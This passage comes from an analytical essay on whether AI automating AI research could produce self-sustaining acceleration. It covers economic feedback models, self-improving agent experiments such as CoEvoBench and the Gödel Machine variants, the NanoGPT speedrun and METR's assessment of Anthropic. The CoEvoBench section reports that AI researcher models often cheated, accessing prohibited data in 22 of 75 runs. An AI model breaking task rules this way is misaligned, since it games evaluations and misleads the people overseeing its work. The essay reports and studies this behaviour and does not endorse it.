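Lasting acceleration therefore requires both the share of tasks and efficiency to improve quickly enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, where 1 is the threshold. The return is 3.45 for the share of tasks (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Growth accelerates in 49 per cent of the simulations, and the result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Growth accelerates in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

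This estimate and the one from Cunningham and colleagues could both be right, although this one sounds more favourable to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether feedback is strong enough now, while AI does part of the work, whereas Tadepalli asks what eventually happens if recent trends continue until AI can do almost all of it. But Tadepalli infers the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizons, and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If computing power for either is a serious bottleneck, 49 per cent is too high.

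### Several loops at once

AI progress also feeds back through the economy. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. It may also speed up research on chip design, which makes computing power cheaper. A single product of elasticities cannot describe these interacting loops.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for a network of research sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The condition uses a table of the effect of each stock (such as algorithmic efficiency or computing power) on the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement, is greater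 than 1.

Suppose that a 1 per cent advance in software increases new progress in software by 0.6 per cent and in chips by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent advance in chips increases new progress in chips by 0.6 per cent and in software by 0.5 per cent. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.6 is less than 1. But if both advance by 1 per cent, each gets a boost of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent, which is just enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds the same effect among laboratories that learn from one another: the industry can cross the threshold while every laboratory remains below it. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss it.

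In one simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

Infinite growth is a sign that the model has stopped describing reality. Ord points out that in standard economic models of this type, progress gets harder at a constant rate, so diminishing returns can never stop it completely. On a fitness landscape, however, progress can stop completely at a peak. The economists' condition therefore determines whether growth would accelerate on a landscape without a nearby peak, but not whether AI is on such a landscape.

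### The time each round takes

The formulas so far assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately, but a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a better system before it can help with the next one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that this delay limits the speed of amplification above the threshold but does not change the threshold itself. If each cycle multiplies a small improvement by 1.5 and takes six months, the improvement can grow by at most half every six months unless the cycle gets shorter, however fast the rest of the research becomes.

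Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. Halving it each time is fast enough, but generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum is infinite. If the generation time is fixed, capability can't reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of generations can take place before then.

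A minimum generation time corrects the lower rows of the first table, where infinitely many doublings fit into one or two years. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord considers it plausible that progress begins at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, and settles into a faster but steady exponential when the generation time cannot fall any further. Progress would eventually slow as capability approaches a ceiling. If each generation improves capability by the same percentage, the acceleration comes entirely from shorter generation times.

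An observer in that second phase might measure a product of elasticities above 1 and expect the acceleration to continue. Ord treats such a measurement as limited evidence for an explosion, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the feedback, not just its present strength. It would also help to know how long each generation takes and how much shorter it could become. Progress does not have to keep accelerating to be disruptive. If AI made research ten times faster and the speedup stopped there, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

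## Gains per round when a fixed system is improved repeatedly

Whether feedback can outweigh rising difficulty depends partly on how fast the difficulty rises when the improver stays the same. A few AI projects record accepted changes and the gain from each, much as biologists do with evolving microbes, and the largest gains tend to come first. An adaptive walk towards a peak would produce this pattern, but so would a ceiling on the score, developers fixing the obvious faults first, a budget running out, or lucky test results being mistaken for improvements.

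### Five AI researchers with a day each

In *CoEvoBench*, five AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-max) act as AI developers. Each has 24 hours, four GPUs and $100 of help from another model to improve a small target system, which consists of a language model and a deliberately minimal harness. The language model has either 9 billion or 2 billion parameters and has not yet been trained to follow instructions. There are five kinds of task: repairing software, operating a computer terminal, using apps, handling telecoms support, and using tools over a long conversation. Each developer model makes three attempts at each kind.

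An AI researcher can study the target's failures in detail on a few visible tasks. It compares candidate versions on a larger selection set, where it sees only the scores. Human experimenters then test its final choice on a third set of tasks.

The larger target model started with a weighted average score of 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra raised it to 31 per cent, Claude Opus 5 to 24 per cent and the other three to between 8 and 12 per cent. For comparison, a version of the target model that could already follow instructions scored 37 per cent with a good harness.

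In runs that improved on the starting system, the first candidate typically produced about three quarters of the total gain. It was the largest step in 25 of 28 such runs. These 28 exclude runs with confirmed cheating, which was common. The AI researcher had accessed prohibited data in 22 of the 75 runs with the larger model.

New bests also became rarer as a run went on. Where an AI researcher tested five or more candidates, its later revisions beat all their predecessors less than half as often as its earlier ones did. But this would happen even if the candidates' scores were random. The second candidate would have a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third a one in three chance, and the ninth a one in nine chance. On average, 32 per cent of candidates two to five would set a new best, compared with 14 per cent of candidates six to nine.

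*CoEvoBench* therefore compares the real runs with copies in which the candidates are shuffled, which removes any upward trend. Early candidates set new bests more often in the real runs than in the shuffled ones, but late candidates did not. So the AI researchers seem to have built on their results at first, but the comparison shows no sign that they did so later.

### Why the first candidate dominates

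The ceiling of 100 per cent cannot explain much of the first candidate's dominance, because most runs ended far below it. The first candidate dominated in all five kinds of task, including software repair, where no AI researcher averaged more than about 24 per cent. A model with 9 billion weights may have a lower ceiling, but most of the AI researchers can't have been close to it. On the app tasks, Qwen3.8-max averaged 5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 38 per cent from the same starting score of zero, so the weaker researcher stalled while improvements were still available.

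Its methods may explain why. On the terminal tasks, Qwen3.8-max trained the target model without benefit, so it generated more training data and trained again. GPT-6 Astra stopped training after one comparison in which training lowered the score. A run can therefore stall because of the improver's limits as well as the landscape's.

Easy fixes probably account for much of the first jump. In software repair, the untrained model could not follow the format that the initial harness required, so almost every attempt failed. A more forgiving interface let it use abilities it already had. Changes to the harness alone raised average scores by 12 points in software repair and 14 in terminal tasks. Because the experimenters chose a weak starting system to leave room for improvement, the large first gain is weak evidence of how a well-built system would improve. Chou and colleagues similarly gave a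 bacterium badly suited enzymes before letting it evolve.

The first candidate can also combine many steps, because the AI researchers could make as many harness edits as they liked before asking for the first score. They averaged between 10 and 30 edits per run. If the first candidate combined ten edits and each later one added two, each later candidate would gain only a fifth as much as the first, even if every edit raised the score by the same amount.

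The time limit could exaggerate the decline. If the first candidate takes half the day, only half remains for all the others, and a long training run may no longer fit.

Noise is a less likely cause. The AI researchers kept whichever candidate scored best on a selection set of as few as 40 tasks, so part of the winning score was probably luck. In one app run, GPT-6 Astra's final candidate solved 42 of 51 selection tasks but only 22 of 51 test tasks. However, each new candidate is another chance at a lucky score, so noise should mostly inflate the later gains. It can also hide some later gains if a lucky early score is too high for better candidates to beat.

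Together, the results are good evidence that current AI researchers make most of their progress early in a short project, but only weak evidence that each further edit gains less, because nobody scored the edits individually.

### When a better harness makes training harmful

The same GPT-6 Astra run shows how improving one part of a system can make another part worse. The table gives the number of selection tasks solved, out of 51.

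| Harness | Original weights | Weights trained under the earlier harness | Weights retrained under the revised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30 | 35 | – |
| Revised | 38 | 34 | 42 |

Training initially helped the target solve five more tasks. The AI researcher then improved how the harness handled logins, file paths and contacts, and with the revised harness the trained weights did worse than the original ones. Training helped again once it was redone on examples from the revised harness.

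This resembles pleiotropy, because the revision improved the functions it targeted but also changed the conditions in which the model had learned to act. The reversal in the value of training is strictly epistasis, because the effect of one change depends on whether another is present.

It can also create a valley in the landscape. Starting from the system that solved 35 tasks, revising the harness alone would have appeared to make performance slightly worse, while revising it and retraining raised the total to 42. An improver that accepted only single changes might have stopped at 35. In the longest run in *CoEvoBench*, which had 16 candidates, only two late candidates set new bests, and both combined a harness revision with retraining. Such paired changes take longer to find and test, which is one reason progress can slow on a rugged landscape while the system is still far from the highest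 peak.

With 51 tasks, differences of four or five could easily be chance. Stronger evidence comes from 35 submitted systems whose weights AI researchers had trained. When the experimenters replaced each system's harness with the reference one, the average score fell from 19.8 to 2.6 per cent. The same change raised the ordinary instruction-following model's score from 30.2 to 37.8 per cent. The trained weights therefore depended heavily on the harness they were trained with, even when another harness was better in general.

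### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) comes closer to self-improvement because its coding agents edit their own code. It keeps earlier agents in an archive, so an accepted change starts a new branch without replacing the old design.

As described earlier, the system's best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although its edits gained only 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. An edit one standard deviation better than average would gain 8.3 points, so four in a row would be enough for the entire rise. The best agent could therefore be the product of only a few successive edits, and we can't tell from so few noisy steps whether gains were shrinking or steady. Part of the best score is also probably luck, since it is the highest score among the many agents the system tested.

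An archive can make progress slow down for reasons unrelated to the landscape. If the system picks each parent at random from all existing agents, the fortieth new agent is on average 4.3 edits away from the original and the eightieth only 5.0, because many later agents descend directly from early ones. Even if every edit gained the same amount, the average performance of new agents would rise much less over the second 40 rounds than over the first 40. Choosing better or more recent parents weakens this effect.

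In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make each edit better informed. In earlier systems of this kind, an agent usually revises itself after seeing a record of one failed task. An agent in their system can also compare its behaviour on two tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. They tested the system against the Huxley–Gödel Machine, giving each 24 edits and 200 evaluations.

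| Tasks | Starting score | Huxley–Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from SWE-bench | 68% | 73% | 78% |
| 60 programming exercises | 51% | 78% | 93% |

Start and end scores cannot show whether the gains shrank from round to round. The five-point advantage on SWE-bench amounts to only three tasks, and the cost of the experiments limited how often Liu and colleagues could repeat them. The advantage on the programming exercises is much larger, and it shrank considerably when they removed either kind of comparison.

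### A simulation with some of the answer built in

Liu and colleagues also simulated the search on an additive landscape, which has one best design and a fixed number of sites that are each right or wrong. Each task depends on k of the sites, and the agent solves it only if all k are right. If d of the L sites are wrong, the share of tasks it can solve is

((L − d)/L)^k

Suppose there are 100 sites and each task depends on four of them. The table compares a blind edit, which targets a random site among all 100, with an edit that targets a random site among the four that a failed task depends on.

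| Wrong sites | Score | Score gained by repairing one more | Chance that a blind edit targets a wrong site | Chance for an edit guided by a failed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.5 points | 50% | 53% |
| 25 | 32% | 1.7 points | 25% | 37% |
| 10 | 66% | 3.0 points | 10% | 29% |
| 1 | 96% | 3.9 points | 1% | 25% |

The model assumes a fixed stock of faults, so the success rate must fall. But each repair adds more to the score than the last, because a task fails if any of its four sites is wrong. These gains keep growing until the score reaches 100 per cent.

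The guided edit always has at least a one in four chance of targeting a fault. As the agent improves, however, failures become harder to find, and much of the difficulty shifts from making good edits to finding out what needs editing. With 50 wrong sites, 94 per cent of tasks fail, but with one wrong site only 4 per cent do, so finding a failure takes about 25 tasks.

Comparing two failures can narrow down where the fault is. If it reduces four suspected sites to two, one of which contains the fault, the chance of targeting the fault rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that sound comparisons raise the chance of a successful repair. This speeds up the search in the model but doesn't change the shape of the landscape. When they assumed that comparisons gave no advantage, their system performed about as well as the Huxley–Gödel Machine. The simulation is useful for comparing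 search methods, but it can't show whether real harnesses have a fixed set of independent faults.

### The same harness in weak and strong systems

In another experiment, they took the harness that had evolved with one language model and used it, unchanged, with two others. This resembles the biologists' test of putting the same mutation into organisms of different fitness.

| Language model | Score with initial harness | Score with evolved harness | Gain |
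|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

The new harness helped models with lower starting scores more, as in diminishing-returns epistasis. The score ceiling does not fully explain this pattern, because odds have no upper limit, and the odds of solving a task rose by a factor of 1.7 for the first model, 2.0 for the second and 3.7 for the third.

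Three models are too few to establish a rule, though, and chance alone could easily move a score on 60 tasks by six points. A model that scored low by bad luck the first time would also tend to show a larger gain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started below a smaller model from the same family and then overtook it, which suggests a bottleneck. The initial harness was probably a poor match for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If so, replacing it helped by fixing that one problem, not because the whole system was far from its best.

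### Training records from 45 minutes to 86 seconds

The longest public series of accepted changes comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The model is comparable to the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. The training text and the accuracy target are fixed, but contributors can change almost anything else. The first listed time was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had submitted 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026).

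The minutes saved per record have to shrink, since a new record can now save at most a minute and a half. The table therefore gives average percentage cuts, which don't have to shrink. They are calculated from the record times in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's public code repository, and from METR's figure for March 2026.

| Records | Period | Minutes | Cut per record | Cut per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
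| 2–11 | May to November 2024 | 45 to 7.2 | 17% | 29% |
| 12–21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 7.2 to 2.93 | 9% | 30% |
| 22–31 | January to September 2025 | 3.01 to 2.66 | 1.3% | 2% |
| 32–41 | September to October 2025 | 2.66 to 2.35 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 42–77 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 1.4% | About 10% |

The gain per record fell steeply at first. Nineteen of the first 20 improvements cut the time by a larger percentage than any of the next 20 did. But the decline was uneven. Record 12 cut the time by 30 per cent, as much as the first improvement.

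After record 21, the average gain stopped falling and stayed close to 1.3 per cent for 56 records, during which the training time more than halved. This looks more like Good and Desai's account of Lenski's bacteria, in which benefits shrink early on and then hold steady, than like a walk whose steps keep shrinking as it nears a peak.

Monthly progress changed differently from the gain per record. Between the first and second rows, the gain per record halved but records came twice as often, so monthly progress hardly changed. In the last two rows, the gain per record was about the same as in the third, but monthly progress was four to six times as fast.

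The choice of scale matters here too. Record 2 cut training time by 30 per cent and record 40 cut it by less than 4 per cent, but record 40 added more to the number of models that one could train in an hour (0.92, compared with 0.58 for record 2).

### Rules, ready-made ideas and effort

The best explanation for the early decline is that contributors made the easy fixes first. METR classified each record by where its main idea came from. Most of the first 20 records imported or adapted existing techniques, and only one used a new invention, a method for updating weights called Muon. A third of the later records used inventions. Over the whole series, imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. The early contributors were therefore catching up with published research, and the gains shrank as they ran out of existing techniques to apply.

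A second track of the contest, with a larger model, shows the effect of a backlog even more clearly. Its first improvement cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, because the organiser scaled up what contributors had already found for the small model. The next six records together only reduced it to 24.5 minutes. The first step contained months of other people's work, so looking at this track alone could give the false impression that returns collapse after one step.

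METR found original ideas both early and late in the series, so the backlog does not mean that contributors ran out of deep ideas. METR also judged that relatively simple changes had produced about 21 of the 31-fold speed-up.

Rule changes make the series less consistent. In November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, models could use no more than 124 million active weights, and contributors did not have to prove statistically that they had met the accuracy target. By October 2025 the rules no longer listed the weight limit, but most contributors had to provide such proof. After record 21, the organisers changed the timing method and banned a software setting that saved about three seconds. These changes and a software update lengthened record 21's time from 2.93 to 3.01 minutes. This 2.8 per cent difference is larger than the gain from each of 18 of the next 20 records.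 Records 22 to 25 also seem to have narrowly missed the accuracy target, though the organisers let them stand.

The NanoGPT speedrun had no fixed budget, but effort varied. No records fell for almost four months after January 2025, and then three in a row each gained less than 1 per cent. The contest looked finished, and one commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* admitted having thought it was saturated. A hobbyist who had been studying language models for about six months then came up with most of the changes behind a further 20 per cent cut in the record time. Biologists similarly mistook the early slowdown in Lenski's experiment for a plateau.

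Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded each record, so we can't calculate the success rate or the gain per attempt. The gain per record may also be steady partly because of how contributors group their changes. They decide when an improvement is worth submitting and how many changes to combine (record 20 combined five). If single changes were getting smaller, contributors could keep the gain per record constant by combining more of them.

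The series does not seem to be near its end. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* predicts an eventual limit but describes several more orders of magnitude as possible, especially with larger changes to the model's architecture. It also suggests that contributors may have tuned some methods too closely to this one contest. As training gets shorter, fixed overhead such as loading data will take up a larger share of the time, so further gains could shrink even if the training methods keep improving at the same rate.

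By April 2026, the official history listed four records credited partly to AI systems, and METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate. One system noticed that the training code had been ignoring a setting for months. Four records are too few to show that AI agents have shallower ideas than people, and these four looked much like recent human records.

The company Prime Intellect ran agents on another version of the contest, where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Their progress could therefore slow because they lacked new ideas, even while people could still find improvements.

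### An improver that stays the same

*CoEvoBench* calls its process recursive because each candidate builds on the last, but the improved target never does the research. GPT-6 Astra does, and it stays the same model throughout the day, apart from the notes and results it collects. In the speedrun, the small language model does not help design faster ways to train it. The human contributors learn and have better AI tools than in 2024, but the contest does not record how much either helps.

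The Darwin and Mendel Gödel Machines are partial exceptions, since an agent's edits change the code that makes the next edits. However, the language model inside the agent and the rules for choosing parents and keeping successors stay the same. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems that go further, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

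Most of these projects provide some evidence about how quickly improvements get harder to find, but almost none about θ, the extra research speed that a better system brings. Measuring θ requires experiments that vary the improver.

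## Whether AI progress as a whole is slowing or speeding up

At the companies that build the most advanced models, each new model helps develop the next, so the improver keeps changing. Staff numbers, budgets and computing power change too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of better models on progress. But recursive self-improvement would probably happen at these companies first, and progress at one of them seems to have sped up.

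### Inside Anthropic

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

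METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times. Most of the public evidence is from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

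That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the same scores in other ways, and the lowest would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

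A single large improvement could also look like a change of pace. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model that scored far above its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and no other change, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and finds that progress was still about 1.6 times as fast after the jump as before it. This is one person's reading of a few points with wide error bars, but it suggests that the jump explains only part of the acceleration.

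METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as the old rate, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

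According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the period for this conclusion as the next year. Each improvement may still be harder to find than the last, but METR saw nothing likely to make the difficulty grow faster than the research effort within that year.

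Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, so we can't tell whether a shift towards capabilities contributed to the acceleration. The assessment is still the best evidence available on a company's internal progress, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

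### Time horizons and other benchmarks

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

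A constant doubling time means steady percentage growth, not acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months. Going from four months to 3.6 raises annual growth from eightfold to about tenfold, but METR also changed the tasks, which could explain the difference. The trend is much better evidence against a slowdown than for a speed-up.

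It is also most informative about tasks that a computer can mark. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more directly. It fitted eight curves to early scores on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later scores, much as Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski did with bacterial fitness. On three measures, a single straight line did badly. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as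 fast.

Several other curves did almost as well, including some that imply continuing acceleration, so Epoch AI could not determine the trend's shape. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

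Reasoning looks like a new dimension in the landscape described earlier. Developers found a new way to improve models that had a lot of room left for gains. Such a discovery can speed up progress even if the improver gets no better, so some of the acceleration since 2024 may have little to do with AI systems doing research.

### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI speeds up research in general, countable discoveries should also be arriving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, collects public records of security flaws, mathematical results and faster algorithms.

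| Series | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June |
| Flaws in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August |
| Flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August |
| New preprints in combinatorics, per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Rating gain of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 points a year | No sign of acceleration |

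Discovery of security flaws has accelerated sharply. The average flaw may matter less, since 12 of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has also grown much more slowly than the number discovered, though attacks can come months or years after discovery.

In an August 2026 study, Cunningham and Rush thought acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. The evidence has become stronger since then, most obviously when the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November.

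None of the seven series on algorithms showed a clear acceleration. Besides Stockfish, they include the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, file compression, and software for planning problems. These series are the closest to adaptive walks, since each records successive improvements to a fixed measure. The steps shrank sharply in the series that tracks the exponent for how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians reduced the best proven value from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six further improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. The exponent cannot be lower than 2, so the steps became tiny while there may still have been much room for improvement.

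Cunningham and Rush were puzzled that AI had not done more for algorithms. One of their several explanations is that people have spent far more on finding security flaws. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free model use for this. Such spending pays for more attempts, so the number of discoveries can rise steeply even if the success rate is falling.

Companies may also be keeping their improvements secret. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to publish it, and Anthropic limits how much its public model Fable 5 will help outsiders with this kind of work. The public series are therefore weak evidence about progress inside the laboratories, but they show that access to capable AI doesn't automatically speed up every search for improvements.

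### More progress from much more work

Progress at Anthropic can speed up even if returns to research diminish steeply. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in capability. If total growth doubles while training compute grows no faster, algorithms must supply 1.5 times the old total, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

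Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. Under this assumption, the laboratory needs nine times as much labour to make algorithms improve three times as fast without extra experiments. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times.

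That much labour is enough only at the start, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and the next ones take more work. Labour therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that, after several months, Anthropic needs about ten times the labour it would have without AI. Its staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

On these figures, ten times the labour produces twice the progress, so each unit of labour produces a fifth as much. Most of the fall comes from labour growing faster than experiments, and the rest from ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra assumes both effects, so the calculation shows that they are compatible with METR's findings, not that they exist. The staff's own figure is only weak confirmation.

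Even if AI caused the acceleration, that also would not show that the improvement feeds on itself. If Anthropic had kept using the same model but run ten times as many copies, AI would have sped up research because of the extra computing power, not because the model had become better at improving AI. Spending on this scale does seem to be happening. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that its researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use doubled their use in about five weeks last summer, to $7,500 a day at list prices. Companies are also hiring, and two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned new staff as a major factor.

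Revenue pays for much of this, and it is growing faster too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has grown fairly steadily at three to four times a year, and Anthropic's at about ten times. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with 90 per cent of the revenue and a company growing tenfold has the rest, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. A measure of AI progress that combines several companies or several kinds of task could accelerate in the same way.

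In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's findings that better models supply much more research labour than expected. The findings also count against the view that a shortage of experiments would cancel out any extra labour, since progress roughly doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate. But the shortage could still become serious later, and part of the acceleration may have come from a period when improvements were unusually easy to find.

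Davidson therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but thinks progress might or might not keep accelerating after that if the supply of computing power were fixed. Even without lasting acceleration, full automation might make progress two to three times faster. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. METR measured the speed of the whole process while outside inputs were still growing, but the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration depends on what would happen if they stopped growing.

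### Algorithms that help larger models more

Past progress in algorithms may have depended on growing computing power more than most estimates suggest. According to one well-known estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements and comparing the computing power each needed to reach the same accuracy.

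Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient, and this hardly varied with the size of the model. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level.

The advantage grows because the two designs respond differently to computing power. As computing power C increases, the part of a model's error that training can remove falls in proportion to

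C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the transformer

To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs computing power proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing power multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's required computing power to the transformer's by about 2.4 (10^0.39).

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to the computing power developers used in 2023. They also calculated the benefit of a later rule, Chinchilla scaling, for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text.

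| Source of the gain | Increase in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The same design change helps a larger, better model more, which is the reverse of diminishing-returns epistasis, where the same mutation helps a fitter organism less. But the larger model is better because it has more computing power, not because it has accumulated other improvements. A closer biological parallel would be a mutation that helps bacteria more when they have more food.

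To test epistasis directly, researchers would make the same change to models that differ in design but use equal computing power. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar when they compared the effects of individual improvements with the effect of the whole set. Together, the improvements made small models 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

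This shortfall could mean diminishing returns, but it can also arise when improvements strengthen each other, because researchers usually measure an improvement by removing it from a finished model. Suppose two improvements quadruple efficiency together but do nothing alone. Removing either one makes the finished model four times less efficient, so multiplying the two results gives 16, although the true combined gain is 4. If most of the separate gains were measured this way, the shortfall means that improvements were worth more in an advanced design than in a primitive one, again the opposite of the usual pattern in microbes.

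The size of the effect is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gave total gains ranging from 485 to 35,860 times. Only two of the changes studied depended on scale. For the others, the percentage gain was about the same in small and large models, which fits neither diminishing nor increasing returns.

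Gains that grow with scale do not necessarily make self-sustaining acceleration more likely. If computing power stopped growing, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too, and researchers might miss new designs that work well only at sizes too large for them to test. Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured progress depends on the starting point. In one example, developers apply the same recent design to ever larger models. The efficiency of these models rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Some of the growth that economists attribute to research may therefore come from larger computers, in which case the return to research is lower than they assume.

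### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress compared with other technologies. But Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam thinks that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

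This is the sceptics' best argument, because it explains how AI could do a large and growing share of research without causing an explosion. If an explosion requires a feedback loop of strength 1, Naam's estimate puts the loop's present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. A loop that weak would eventually make algorithmic progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster than without feedback.

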